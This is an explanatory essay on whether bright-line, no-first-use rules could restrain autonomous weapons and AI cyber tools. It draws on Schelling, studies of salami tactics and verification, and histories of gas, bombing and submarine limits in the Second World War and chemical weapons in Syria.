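# Clear Rules Against the First Use of Dangerous AI Weapons and Cyber Tools

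## How a clear limit is supposed to stop escalation, and what checking it requires

A rule against first use is a commitment not to be the first to use a particular weapon against an adversary. Each side may keep the weapon, train with it and reply in kind if the other breaks the rule, and the expectation of that reply is a large part of what deters both sides from breaking it. The best-known cases are poison gas, which Britain and Germany both stocked during the Second World War but never fired at each other's armies, and nuclear weapons, which China has promised since 1964 never to use first. Since the 2010s, diplomats, military officers and AI researchers have asked whether such a rule could hold for two newer capabilities: autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated, and AI-driven cyber tools, which can enter, spy on or damage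 computer systems without permission.

The rules discussed here are bright-line rules, limits simple enough that all sides can tell whether an act crosses them without weighing the circumstances. "Do not use gas" qualifies, but "Do not use disproportionate force" does not, because two honest lawyers can disagree about the same air strike. Supporters hope that bright-line rules will stop escalation in which each side goes a little further than before and no single step seems worth a fight. Doubters answer that such a rule does little if nobody can tell when a piece of software has broken it.

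### Possession, first deployment, first use

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a study of past attempts at arms control from ancient bans on poison to modern treaties, sorts agreements by the stage of a weapon's life at which they apply. Some prevent access to the underlying technology. Others allow the technology but ban making or stockpiling the weapon, or limit the numbers. A third group restricts only what armies do with the weapon in war. For AI weapons, the useful distinction is between possession, first deployment and first use. First deployment is the first fielding or release of a capability so that someone can use it, whether or not anyone does. First use is its first employment against an adversary in a conflict or crisis.

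A drone that can circle over a front for hours and dive on armoured vehicles might have two modes. In the ordinary mode, it sends a picture to an operator, who approves each attack. In the second, the software attacks on its own. A ban on possession would forbid the army to have the second mode at all, even on a test range. A ban on first deployment would let the army build and test it, but not hand it to a combat unit before an adversary has done the same. A rule against first use would let the unit carry the drone to the front with the second mode installed, and the army would break the rule only when the drone picked out a vehicle and attacked it without anyone's approval.

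Another example is an AI agent that can get into a power grid's control systems and open the breakers. A government possesses it once a working copy is on a government server. An agency deploys it by giving it to an operational unit, and a company that develops one deploys it by opening it to customers. First use comes when somebody turns the agent against an adversary's grid, but that moment is harder to identify than it is for a drone. A drone can stay in a depot, affecting nobody, until it is used, whereas the agent has to be inside the foreign network, perhaps for months, before it can do harm on command. The government that put it there will call its presence preparation, while the grid's owner will call it an attack. A rule for cyber tools therefore needs an explicit threshold for what counts as first use. It could be entry into the network, or only the opening of the first breaker.

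Rules on use require the least of governments, since nobody has to give up a weapon on trust. When such a rule becomes established, with or without a treaty, it creates a non-use norm, a shared expectation that even those who have the capability will not use it. The drawback is that everyone stays ready to break the norm at short notice.

### Why limits in war tend to be absolute

Enemies at war seldom negotiate rules. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the American economist Schelling (1980) examined how they can arrive at some anyway. He had asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if neither could contact the other. A majority chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. The station's only advantage over many other places was that each person could expect the other to think of it. A focal point is an outcome like this, which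 parties settle on without agreement because it stands out to all of them.

Schelling applied the idea to war in *Arms and Influence* (1966), using gas as an example. A rule allowing "some gas" would have required an understanding about how much, where and against whom. Gas might have been allowed only against soldiers, or only for an army defending its own soil, and some such rule might even have suited both sides better than a ban. But neither side could guess which rule the other had in mind, and a wrong guess might have ended restraint altogether. Both sides could understand "no gas" without guessing. A difference in kind also provides a natural place to stop, which a scale of quantities usually lacks. A side that has put up with ten gas shells, for example, has little reason to escalate over the eleventh.

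All this assumes that enemies share some interest even while they fight. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reproduces a passage in which he gives the end of the war with Japan as an example. The United States had a reason to leave a Japanese government in place, because it wanted one that could still order its soldiers on the Pacific islands to surrender.

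The historical record gives the argument fair support. Scharre and Lamberth find that complete bans on a weapon have generally worked better than rules that allowed it only in some circumstances. Limits on submarines and bombers were partial rules of this kind, and in wartime the countries fighting widened their targets. There are exceptions. The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions read like complete bans, but their drafters put complicated exemptions into the definitions. The US-Soviet missile treaties were openly complicated, yet several lasted for years, partly because only two parties had to agree and the rules applied in peacetime.

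A ban on AI as a whole would not provide such a clear limit. Scharre and Lamberth observe that "no AI" is less clear than "no gas" because people disagree about what counts as AI, and they compare a general ban to a nineteenth-century promise to fight without industry. A ban on a single application can be much clearer. Their model is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which prohibits lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently but does not ban "dazzlers", which blind temporarily, or limit the power of the beam. Because the rule depends on what the weapon is for, changes in laser technology have not made it obsolete. A similar rule would be hard to write for autonomous weapons, though, because the drone described above has the same purpose, destroying armoured vehicles, whether or not a person approves the attack.

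### Salami tactics and a worked example

An absolute limit is supposed to prevent salami tactics, in which an intruder begins with an offence too small to provoke a reaction and escalates by degrees. The name comes from Mátyás Rákosi, Hungary's Communist leader in the late 1940s, who described the piecemeal removal of his rivals as slicing salami. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, instead credits children with inventing the tactic. A child told not to go in the water sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then wades, and at each step he can argue that hardly anything has changed. Before long his parent is calling to him not to swim out of sight. This kind of escalation is possible where no sharp difference in kind separates a small offence from a large one.

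*Salami Tactics* (2021), a study of how states expand their territory, treats each slice as a fait accompli, a deliberate change to the status quo made without the adversary's consent. The adversary must then either accept the new situation or try to reverse it. A wider patrol route or a new fort can be a slice. The tactic differs from a single seizure because each gain may lead to more.

An example with invented numbers shows why a sensible defender gives way. Suppose a challenger can advance in ten steps, and the defender loses 1 unit with each step. Retaliating would stop the advance, but the defender would lose 3 units by doing so. At the first step, the defender compares a loss of 1 with a loss of 3 and does nothing. At the second step, the first loss is already past, so the comparison is the same, and so on to the tenth. The defender loses 10 units in total because at each step it was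 unwilling to lose 3. This happens whenever the defender would lose more by retaliating than from one step, but less than from the whole series.

A bright line changes the comparison. If both sides understand the first step as the start of the whole series, the defender would lose 10 by letting it pass but only 3 by retaliating. The challenger can work this out too, so it expects retaliation and does not take the first step. A far-sighted defender could reason this way without a line, but a public line also removes the defender's doubt about whether the challenger means to go on and the challenger's doubt about how the defender is counting its losses.

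The position of the line also matters. A line after the fourth step protects the remaining six and is still worth defending, but one after the seventh protects only three, which are worth no more than the defender would lose by retaliating, so the threat to retaliate is not credible. This is an argument for drawing the line early for a new weapon, before most of the steps it could prevent have been taken.

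The example assumes that retaliation works, that the defender will carry it out, and that the defender can see the crossing. The chance of retaliation is the chance that the defender notices a crossing multiplied by the chance that it then acts. Suppose a completed advance gains the challenger 10 and retaliation leaves it 10 worse off than at the start. The challenger then gains on average by advancing if the chance of retaliation is below one half. If the defender notices a crossing seven times in ten, and acts on seven in ten of those it notices, the chance of retaliation is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the challenger gains slightly on average, although neither figure looks alarming alone. With a cyber tool, the calculation must also include the chance of attribution, which means establishing who carried out an act. A government that has found an intruder in its power grid may still not know whom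 to punish.

### How challengers get round a line

Schelling's parent loses because "in the water" was never clear enough. In *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, the political scientist Altman (2015) studies how challengers look for a way past a declared red line. He argues that the challenger takes as much as possible without crossing the line and openly firing on the other side, while the defender tries to draw lines that leave nothing to take. The established view is that states in a crisis compete in showing resolve, and the side that seems readier to fight gets its way. Altman traces his pattern through the Berlin Blockade of 1948–49, the Cuban Missile Crisis, and a list he compiled of all land grabs since 1918. States gained territory far more often by taking it than by threatening a neighbour into handing it over. Two-thirds of the land grabs targeted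 a grey area, either an island lying between two countries or a stretch where the border was ambiguous.

In later lecture slides titled *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, Altman (2018) compares the fait accompli to an armed robber snatching a wallet without shooting or making threats, betting that the owner will not attack to get it back. The bet often succeeds. Altman counts 36 seizures of islands since 1918, and one of them, in the Falklands, led to war.

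It is unclear how far this applies to weapons. The two-thirds figure describes where land grabs happened, so it does not by itself show how many grey areas challengers left alone, though Altman does conclude that land grabs are more likely in such areas and more likely to succeed there without war. The other third crossed lines with no geographical gap. Genuine slicing, in which a state makes one gain after another from the same neighbour, has also been uncommon in peacetime. The few examples include Germany in the 1930s and the India–China frontier around 1960. Using a weapon also differs from seizing land in that an army can use a forbidden weapon and then stop, whereas an island remains seized.

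Altman counts four weaknesses in red lines that invite a fait accompli, each in essence a type of grey area. A line can be arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or impossible to verify, and rules for weapons can have the same weaknesses. A ban on swarms of more than fifty drones would be arbitrary, because nothing significant changes at fifty-one. A requirement for "adequate human control" is imprecise until somebody defines "adequate". The pre-war ban on gas in projectiles is the standard example of an incomplete rule. As Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, it did not technically cover the German attack at Ypres in 1915, which released chlorine from canisters. A rule about the drone's second mode may be clear and complete but still impossible to verify, because an outside observer cannot tell which mode was running.

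Stating a limit clearly also does not make the threat behind it believable. "A clear declaratory policy is no panacea," Altman warns. He prefers tripwires, small forces placed where an attacker would have to kill them and so bring their government into the fight. He cites the Western garrisons in Berlin as a precedent, but adds that stationing such troops can itself be provocative. It is hard to say what would serve as a tripwire inside a computer network.

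### Whether a clear line permits everything short of it

Some critics worry less about breaches of a rule than about what a government can do while keeping it. Iran's nuclear programme is the usual example. According to Brewer and Miller (2021), in *A Redline for Iran?*, Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent at the end of 2021, against the 90 percent usual for weapons, and was probably about a month from having enough material for a bomb. American presidents had said for years that Iran would not get a nuclear weapon, but Iran could do all this without crossing that line. Building a warhead that a missile could carry would have taken perhaps a year or two more, but inspectors did not track that work, so a line at the finished weapon fell at the stage outsiders could observe least. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, objects to the focus on red lines itself, arguing that early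 efforts to stop an Iranian bomb concentrated too much on fixing one red line, and that a preference for tangible indicators drew attention away from what the other government was trying to achieve.

Acts that stop short of a limit can also weaken the limit. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, North Korea kept each of a long series of limited attacks below the level that would bring retaliation from South Korea and the United States, and together the attacks were meant to make the alliance's commitment look porous.

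Supporters of bright lines can answer part of this. As the ten-step calculation shows, the defender would not have resisted the lower steps without the line either, so drawing it gives up little. A government can also be exact about the forbidden act but vague about its response, which leaves the challenger unsure how close it can safely come. And it can reserve protests and sanctions for conduct that stops short of the line. This answer fails where most of the harm comes from conduct below the line. For example, a rule against autonomous attack would permit a drone that chooses its own target and gives the operator two seconds to object. If armies came to fight that way, both sides could keep the rule and benefit very little from it.

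### When arms control has worked

Whether a limit lasts depends only partly on its wording. Scharre and Lamberth divide the other factors into the limit's desirability and its feasibility. Desirability depends on how a weapon's military value compares with what they call its horribleness, which includes cruel wounds, harm to civilians, or a tendency to unsettle a crisis or a social order. States have largely renounced chemical weapons but kept nuclear weapons, which are far more horrible, because nuclear weapons are uniquely effective. Military value does not always decide the outcome, however. Gas is of some use in battle even when it kills nobody, because it forces the enemy to fight in masks that restrict sight and breathing, yet most armies have forgone it.

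Fear of retaliation in kind is a major reason states keep to such limits. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study by the political scientist James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other, and restraint by only one side was rare. Whether a promise of restraint was legally binding seems to have mattered little.

In this scheme, a limit's feasibility depends on four things. The first is clarity about how much restraint is required. The second is the capacity to comply. Good faith is not enough, because governments have imperfect control of their forces, and a rule that a pilot can break by mistake is fragile, as the bombing of cities in 1940 showed. Software makes this worse, since a faulty update could break a rule that the government meant to keep. The third is the ability of states to verify one another's conduct,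 though not necessarily through inspectors. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 on gas had no inspection system, and the first American and Soviet limits on strategic missiles relied on each side's own satellites and other intelligence. The fourth is the number of states that must agree, since a limit is more feasible when it needs fewer.

These conditions are drawn from a long series of cases, in which success is a matter of judgement and degree, and they cannot be used to work out how much clarity would offset a given military value. They are mostly discouraging for limits on autonomous weapons and cyber tools, because the technology is widely available, many states would have to join, and nobody yet knows how useful the weapons will be. That uncertainty also has an advantage, since an army can more easily renounce a weapon it does not yet rely on.

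### What there is to check

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps a rule. Rules against possessing, deploying and using a weapon or cyber tool require quite different evidence.

| What a party claims | The drone | The cyber tool |
|---|---|---|
| "We do not have it" | No version of the software, anywhere, contains the autonomous mode | No server holds a copy of the agent |
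| "We have not deployed it" | Drones with combat units lack the mode, and the units cannot quickly load it | No operational unit or customer has access, and no copy waits in a foreign network |
| "We have not used it" | A person approved every attack | Nobody has run the agent against an adversary |

Possession of gas is hard to verify because a state can hide a stockpile, but its use is easy to verify because the soldiers under attack know about it and everyone else soon does too. Missile forces are even easier to monitor because silos are large and don't move. With drones, use is harder to verify than possession. A burnt-out tank looks the same whether a person or a program chose it as a target, so the only evidence the victim is sure to have doesn't show which. After a cyberattack, the victim may see the damage clearly but still be unsure who caused it. Lamberth and Scharre think that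 intrusive inspection, limits on visible features such as size and payload, or restrictions on computing hardware might help with software-based weapons, but they expect all of these to be hard.

Letting inspectors look more closely is the natural remedy, but access that proves compliance can also expose weaknesses to an adversary. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman attribute the rarity of arms control to this transparency–security trade-off. An inspector who reads the drone's targeting code to confirm that the second mode is missing also learns which shapes the drone recognises, and so how to build a decoy. A deal is possible only if the least access that would reveal cheating is no more than the most the inspected state can grant without endangering itself. Otherwise the two governments cannot reach an agreement, even if both sincerely prefer restraint.

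Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why some technologies fall on the wrong side by looking at how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian use, and how deeply the technology is built into civilian life. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) retells their contrast between missiles in silos and biological weapons. A silo resembles nothing in civilian industry, while a fermenter may hold beer, vaccine or a biological agent, and it stands in a factory full of commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. Poor distinguishability raises *a*, because the inspector has to look harder, and deep integration lowers *b*, because inspection puts more at risk. Cyber tools do badly on both. A program that finds flaws to exploit is much the same as one that finds flaws to repair, and banks, hospitals and software firms all need the latter. Daley places large clusters of AI chips somewhere between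 the silo and the fermenter.

Better instruments may not resolve disputes over verification. Daley describes a loop in which a state that fears spying restricts what it shares, the gaps leave its rival unsure, and the rival demands more access, which revives the fear. How much doubt to accept is ultimately a political choice. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Neither number came from seismology. That year's treaty did not ban underground tests, the kind that would have required inspections.

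Applying these arguments to an actual limit means answering four questions: what the limit was and who knew of it, what pressure there was to break it, what happened step by step, and how anyone could check compliance. The question about pressure is easy to skip, but an army that never wanted a weapon will keep any rule against it, so its restraint doesn't show whether the rule would have held under pressure.

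## Poison gas, city bombing and submarines in the Second World War

Britain and Germany entered the Second World War with three limits on how they would fight each other. They would not use poison gas or bomb civilians, and their submarines would not sink a merchant ship before getting the people aboard to safety. The submarine rule broke down within weeks and the bombing rule within about a year, but neither country ever used gas on the other. *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro, 1994) compares the three limits because they applied in the same war between the same enemies, so different stakes cannot explain why only one held. In 1939 both governments wanted all three to hold, although both thought the forbidden methods had military value.

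### A promise not to use gas first

The rule against using poison gas came out of a conference that met in Geneva in May 1925 to negotiate a treaty on the arms trade. The United States proposed restricting gas exports. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) recounts that the proposal ran into the problem of dual use, because many toxic chemicals had ordinary commercial uses and the delegates had no good way to identify illegitimate shipments. Countries without a chemical industry also objected that an export ban would leave them unable to respond to a neighbour that made its own gas. The conference therefore dropped the export restrictions and banned use instead. The Geneva Protocol did not restrict manufacture, although the French delegate René Viviani had argued five years earlier that nobody could prevent the use of gas without preventing its manufacture.

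The Protocol, barely a page long, bans its parties from using "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" in war and binds them "as between themselves". Zanders draws two consequences from that last phrase. The Protocol is a contract, so a country attacked with gas may reply with gas. It also protects only other parties, which left out colonies, insurgents and any state that had not joined. Many governments stated these limits when they ratified. France's reservation of 1926, cited by the American non-profit NTI, released France from its obligations towards any enemy whose forces or allies broke the rule. Reservations like this one turned the ban into a promise not to use gas first, and countries could still stockpile as much as they liked.

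According to Scharre and Lamberth, Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas, which blisters the skin and lungs. Hermann Ochsner, the general in charge of German chemical warfare, thought gas favoured the attacker, who could choose the time and place while the defender struggled to stay protected. Britain planned to use gas if Germany invaded, chiefly against captured ports, where dockworkers would have no protection. The United States, which did not ratify the Protocol until 1975, considered using gas in the invasion of Japan.

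### Victims who could not reply

The rule against gas had already failed in Ethiopia. Italy, a party to the Protocol, invaded in October 1935, and its aircraft dropped mustard gas on soldiers and civilians. Emperor Haile Selassie described the gas to the League of Nations on 30 June 1936 and asked what it intended to do, in a speech reproduced by BlackPast, an online reference site on Black history. Britain had sent military observers to the combat areas, as SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes, so the League's members did not have to rely on the emperor's word. Three days after the speech, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told his colleagues that they had kept silent because they did not know the truth. The committee also kept silent out of caution. When Italian aircraft bombed Red Cross field hospitals in the same war, it avoided denouncing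 the attacks publicly because it wanted to stay neutral and feared angering Italy, according to the ICRC's *The cross in the crosshairs*.

Japan, which had signed the Protocol without ratifying it, used small amounts of gas against the Chinese, who had none to retaliate with. By 1942 the British army had reports that left little doubt about this, but it decided to ignore them because retaliating might have led Japan to use gas against India. By 1944 India was out of danger, yet the British chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence. They had reacted similarly in 1940, when a commander in the Middle East reported that Italy was preparing to use gas in Ethiopia again and suggested threatening retaliation. London refused, and the War Office cabled that if the Italians did use gas, "Publicity should not (repeat not) be given to the fact."

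So the major powers' norm against using gas on each other depended partly on their willingness to overlook its use on others. Gas use is also harder to verify than it looks, because the victims' allies may not want to know or may be unable to check. When Churchill promised Stalin in 1942 that Britain would use gas on Germany if Germany used it on the Soviet Union, many of his military advisers were alarmed because they could not have verified a Soviet report of a gas attack.

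### Accidents that nobody used as a pretext

On 2 December 1943 German bombers raided the harbour at Bari, in Allied-held southern Italy. One bomb hit an American supply ship, the *John Harvey*, carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs that the Allies had brought to Italy in case Germany used gas first. The mustard ran into water full of sailors from the sinking ships and drifted over the town in clouds. Legro puts the dead at some 1,000 civilians as well as soldiers, but does not distinguish deaths caused by the gas from those caused by the bombing.

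Strictly speaking, nobody had broken the rule. But people in an Allied port were dying of gas after a German air raid, and the Allies could easily have blamed the deaths on a German gas attack. Germany could have taken the cargo as proof that the Allies were about to start using gas. Neither side did so. The Allies censored mail from their bases and told doctors to describe the injuries only in general terms. When it became clear that they could not keep the accident secret, the Combined Chiefs of Staff prepared a statement admitting it and repeating that Allied policy was not to use gas unless the enemy did so first.

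Bari was the worst of several such incidents. In September 1939 Polish troops defending a bridge at Jaslo used mustard gas and killed several Germans. The German command assumed, correctly, that the Polish high command had not ordered it, though Legro thinks this was more hope than analysis. General Halder, the army's chief of staff, stopped the Foreign Ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In the summer of 1941 twelve German soldiers in the east had mustard gas wounds. Their commanders conceded that a single Soviet gas bomb might have fallen, and did not pursue the matter. At Anzio in 1944 a German shell hit an Allied chemical store and sent a cloud towards the German lines. The Allied commander told his German counterpart that it was an accident, and the German accepted his explanation.

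### How "military objectives" came to include cities

No treaty on bombing was in force in 1939. Lawyers meeting at The Hague in 1923 had drafted rules that would have forbidden bombing "for the purpose of terrorizing the civilian population" and allowed it against military objectives, but governments never adopted them. Away from the front, the draft forbade a crew to attack a target it could not hit without bombing civilians indiscriminately. Near the front, the draft allowed a crew to bomb a town if it had reason to think that enough troops were there to justify the danger to the inhabitants. When the war began, President Roosevelt asked the warring governments not to bomb civilians or "unfortified cities" so long as their enemies did the same, and Britain, France and Germany agreed.

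Germany bombed Warsaw almost immediately. It argued that the Hague rules of 1907 protected only undefended cities, and Warsaw had defences. Since hardly any city's defences could stop bombers, this reading left the rule protecting very little. Poland's air force managed only one raid on Germany in return, against a factory at Ohlau.

Germany was far more careful against Britain. Hitler forbade air attacks even on the British fleet unless Britain attacked first. The Royal Air Force (RAF) attacked German ships but avoided targets on land, where a bomb that missed was likely to kill civilians.

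That changed in May 1940. Scharre and Lamberth attribute the change to the German bombing of Rotterdam, which killed about 1,000 people, though Allied newspapers reported 30,000 deaths. The dates only partly support this. British bombers had already raided Mönchengladbach on the night of 11–12 May, possibly by accident or without the cabinet's approval. The Germans bombed Rotterdam on the 14th, and the British government formally approved a bombing offensive on the 15th. The RAF's targets were oil plants, railways and factories, which counted as military objectives. But they stood in cities such as Essen and Cologne, and the crews' aim was so poor that in practice they were bombing the cities.

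Germany hardly reacted. Hitler reportedly assumed that someone on the British side had panicked under the strain of the battle for France. The Luftwaffe later made small raids on Britain, under orders to avoid needless civilian deaths. In Directive 17, on 1 August, Hitler ordered it to attack airfields, aircraft factories and the RAF's supplies, and reserved for himself any decision on "terror attacks as measures of reprisal".

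On the night of 24 August, twelve German bombers looking for aircraft factories and oil refineries at Rochester and Thameshaven, twenty miles east of London, flew too far and bombed the capital, killing four people. The next day Churchill ordered a reprisal, and about 100 bombers set out for Berlin, which also had factories and railways. In a furious speech, Hitler promised to "eradicate" British cities. On 7 September the Luftwaffe began the Blitz with a mass attack on London's docks, a military objective surrounded by some of the city's most crowded streets.

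Churchill probably did not simply mistake the August raid for the deliberate start of a campaign against London. It involved only twelve aircraft and did light damage, and he had been asking since July about bombing Berlin, with 1 September as the planning date. Legro also reports an uncorroborated claim that British codebreakers knew Hitler had put London off limits.

The last step was to make factory workers themselves the target. A British study in August 1941 had found that only about one in three crews who believed they had attacked their target had come within five miles of it. The RAF could either stop bombing Germany at night or choose targets large enough to hit. In February 1942 the Air Ministry told Bomber Command to concentrate on the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers, and to aim at built-up areas rather than particular dockyards or factories. By the RAF's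 own estimate, this area bombing destroyed at least 40 percent of each of more than twenty German cities.

The sequence resembles the salami tactics of Schelling's wading child, but nobody planned it. Each side thought it was retaliating for the last raid, and until 1942 each could say it was still aiming at military objectives.

### Why submarines could not rescue crews

Britain and Germany had both accepted the submarine rule in writing. The London treaty of 1930, which the major powers reaffirmed in 1936, forbade a submarine to sink a merchant ship without first putting the passengers and crew in a place of safety. Lifeboats counted as safe only if the weather was calm enough and land or another ship was near enough. A ship lost this protection if it persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search.

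These rules came from the age of surface warships. A cruiser could stop a merchant ship, inspect its papers, take the crew aboard and put some of its own sailors on the captured ship to sail it into port. A submarine had no room for prisoners and no sailors to spare. It was safe only while hidden, but to give a warning it had to surface and wait within range of a ship that could ram it or open fire. By 1939 a merchant ship could also radio its position to the nearest warship or aircraft.

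This problem had already appeared in the First World War. Britain began arming merchant ships in 1913. It said publicly that the guns were only for defence, but secretly instructed captains to fire on a submarine that was clearly pursuing them, even if it had done nothing hostile yet. In January 1916 the United States pointed out that such guns made it impossible for a submarine to stop and search a ship, and it asked one side to stop arming ships and the other to stop sinking them without warning. Neither agreed, and in 1917 Germany dropped all restrictions on submarine attacks. The later treaties restored the rule against sinking merchant ships without warning but did not solve the problem of armed merchant ships.

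On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, Hitler ordered the navy to obey the rules. That evening the German submarine U-30 torpedoed the British liner *Athenia* off Ireland, and 112 people died. The submarine's captain, Fritz-Julius Lemp, claimed he had mistaken the liner for an armed cruiser zigzagging without lights, although the evening was clear and the liner had its lights on and was not zigzagging. Britain assumed that the sinking was deliberate and tightened its defences, and German submarine officers then cited the British measures as a reason to loosen their own orders. Within weeks they had permission to attack without warning any ship that was unmistakably hostile, that sailed without lights near Britain or that used its radio when stopped. Each exception had some justification, since a ship that radios a submarine's position is acting as a scout. By October Germany had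 lifted its restrictions on sinking most British ships. Britain followed in the spring of 1940, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

Anyone checking compliance would have had to rely on the captain's own log. A German naval staff memorandum of 22 September 1939 proposed giving "silent approval" to sinking darkened ships in waters that only British vessels used, provided the captains wrote in their war diaries that they had mistaken the ships for warships. Karl Dönitz, who commanded the submarines, testified after the war that the navy never issued this proposal as an order, but Lemp gave the same excuse.

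### Explaining the difference

Scharre and Lamberth say the rule against gas survived largely because it was simple, which made "no gas" a natural focal point. Bombing and submarine attack were lawful in some circumstances and forbidden in others, so there was room to argue about the circumstances. They add that gas was easier to control, because it could stay in depots under central command until a government decided to use it, while a lost navigator could bomb the wrong city.

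Legro looks instead at what he calls organisational culture, a service's settled beliefs about the right way to fight. Officers prepare for a forbidden method that suits those beliefs and treat an enemy's accidental use of it as a provocation, but they play down such accidents when the method does not suit them. Hugh Trenchard, the RAF's first chief, had built the service around bombing cities and put the effect on morale at twenty times the material damage. The Luftwaffe existed mainly to support the army. German submariners trained to attack trade, but British admirals thought of submarines as a weapon for weaker navies. Neither army liked gas. British officers resented the civilian chemists who came with it, and the Germans found that it slowed the fast-moving attacks they relied on.

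| | Gas | City bombing | Submarine attacks on merchant ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | None at all | Only military objectives | Only once everyone aboard is safe |
| Military culture | Unwelcome in both armies | Central to the RAF, secondary for the Luftwaffe | Central to German submariners, unwelcome in the Royal Navy |
| Expected usefulness | Disputed, and lower against troops with masks | High in Britain, lower in Germany | High in Germany, low in Britain |
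| Fear of reprisal | Strong on both sides | Strong on both sides | Weaker in Germany, which depended less on sea trade |

These three cases cannot show whether the rule against gas held between Britain and Germany because it was simple or because neither side's forces much wanted to use gas, since both were true. Britain and Germany dreaded having their cities bombed and bombed each other anyway, so fear of retaliation was not enough to make a rule hold. The use of gas in Ethiopia and China suggests that this fear was still necessary, since the attackers there did not have to fear retaliation in kind.

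Two episodes from the war suggest that a complicated or vague rule fails only when someone wants to exploit it. On 12 December 1939 the British submarine *Salmon* sighted the German liner *Bremen* at 2,000 yards. The *Salmon* surfaced and ordered the liner to stop for a search, as the treaty required, but a German aircraft forced it to dive. The *Bremen* was carrying troops, so the *Salmon* could lawfully have torpedoed her. German submarines had abandoned the same complicated rule weeks earlier. Likewise, Germany let the British raids of May 1940 pass, although the bombing rule was as vague for Germany as for anyone else.

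Both episodes have other explanations. The Royal Navy's surface ships had already driven much of Germany's merchant fleet off the seas, so Britain gave up little by sparing a liner. Hitler hoped for peace with Britain in the summer of 1940. Legro replies that German restraint continued after July, when it was clear that Britain would fight on, but the raid on London came only a few weeks later.

The hardest question is whether military culture explains the restraint or whether gas was simply not very useful. Scharre and Lamberth argue that both sides had learned from the First World War how little gas could achieve. It killed about 90,000 people, under 1 percent of the war's dead, and did not change the outcome. In their view, using it again would mainly have brought retaliation in kind. Legro cites British staff papers to the contrary. In a 1939 review, the staff expected gas to play a larger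 part than in the last war, and after trials that December the army called it "a potential weapon of great value". If he is right, gas looked less useful partly because the services had neglected to develop it, and the officers who judged it were not impartial. When the British chiefs of staff considered gas in 1944, the RAF led the opposition because gas bombs would displace explosives and incendiaries, even though its own bombing had not worked as intended. The German objection is harder to attribute to culture, because gas really would have clogged the supply lines of an army trying to advance quickly.

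*The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow 2009) finds that over the whole twentieth century, armies generally followed the treaties on chemical weapons, while limits on attacking civilians generally failed. This fits the pattern, but the gas rule was equally simple in all those wars, so they cannot show how a complicated one would have fared. The most likely explanation for 1939–45 is that wording and culture mattered at different moments. The bombing rule gave way in small steps because a raid on a factory district could pass for compliance, which a gas attack could not. After Jaslo and Bari, when the enemy could appear to have broken the gas rule, the rule's wording did not help. It survived because officers on both sides preferred to believe the incidents were accidents.

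### The gas line in Syria

After the war, states gradually replaced the promise not to use gas first with a full ban. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbids its parties to make, keep or use chemical weapons, whatever an enemy does. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch them destroy their stocks. Syria had not joined the convention when its civil war began in 2011. It was a party to the Geneva Protocol, but NTI notes that the protocol implicitly leaves out civil wars.

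On 20 August 2012 President Obama told reporters that a red line for him would be seeing "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized". This was closer to "some gas" than to "no gas", because it was unclear how much would cross the line. In June 2013 his government announced that Syrian forces had used sarin, a nerve agent, in several small attacks that had killed 100 to 150 people. In response, it promised the rebels more military support. On 21 August 2013 rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, a group of suburbs outside Damascus, and killed many hundreds of people, 1,429 by the American count.

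Obama prepared air strikes but decided to ask Congress first. While Congress hesitated, Russia and the United States agreed that Syria would join the Convention and surrender its chemical weapons. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country in June 2014. The warning had not prevented the attack, but the threat of force behind it led to a disarmament that bombing could hardly have achieved.

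UN inspectors were already in Damascus when the rockets fell, investigating earlier reports of chemical weapons use. They were working under a procedure that the UN had set up in 1987, during the Iran–Iraq War, with the Geneva Protocol as its legal basis. In Ghouta they collected blood, urine and hair from survivors, and soil and rocket fragments from the impact sites. Several laboratories found sarin or its breakdown products in most of the samples. At some sites the inspectors could also tell from the impact marks which direction the rockets had come from. Their mandate covered whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them.

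By April 2014, before the last declared chemicals had left Syria, helicopters were dropping barrels of chlorine on villages in the north of the country. Chlorine was the gas used at Ypres, but towns also use it to purify water, so Syria could lawfully keep it. The Convention covers such chemicals through what Zanders calls the General Purpose Criterion, under which the intended purpose decides whether a toxic chemical is a weapon. Dropping chlorine on a village was therefore as clear a violation as firing a sarin rocket, though in practice the threshold had become less clear. The attacks were small, most killed few people or nobody, and no outside government used force in response to one until 2018. As in Ethiopia, many of the victims were civilians who had no masks and could not retaliate.

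Chlorine use is also harder to prove. The gas disperses quickly and the chloride it leaves behind is common in soil, so OPCW investigators had to rely more on ruptured cylinders, patients' symptoms and witnesses. Sarin can leave much more evidence. After it killed more than 80 people at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, a joint UN and OPCW team compared chemical markers in samples from the attack with those in a sarin ingredient from Syria's declared stockpile. The markers matched, and the team concluded that the Syrian government was responsible. Russia rejected the finding and vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate.

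## Nuclear weapons: no-first-use pledges, inspections and human control of launch

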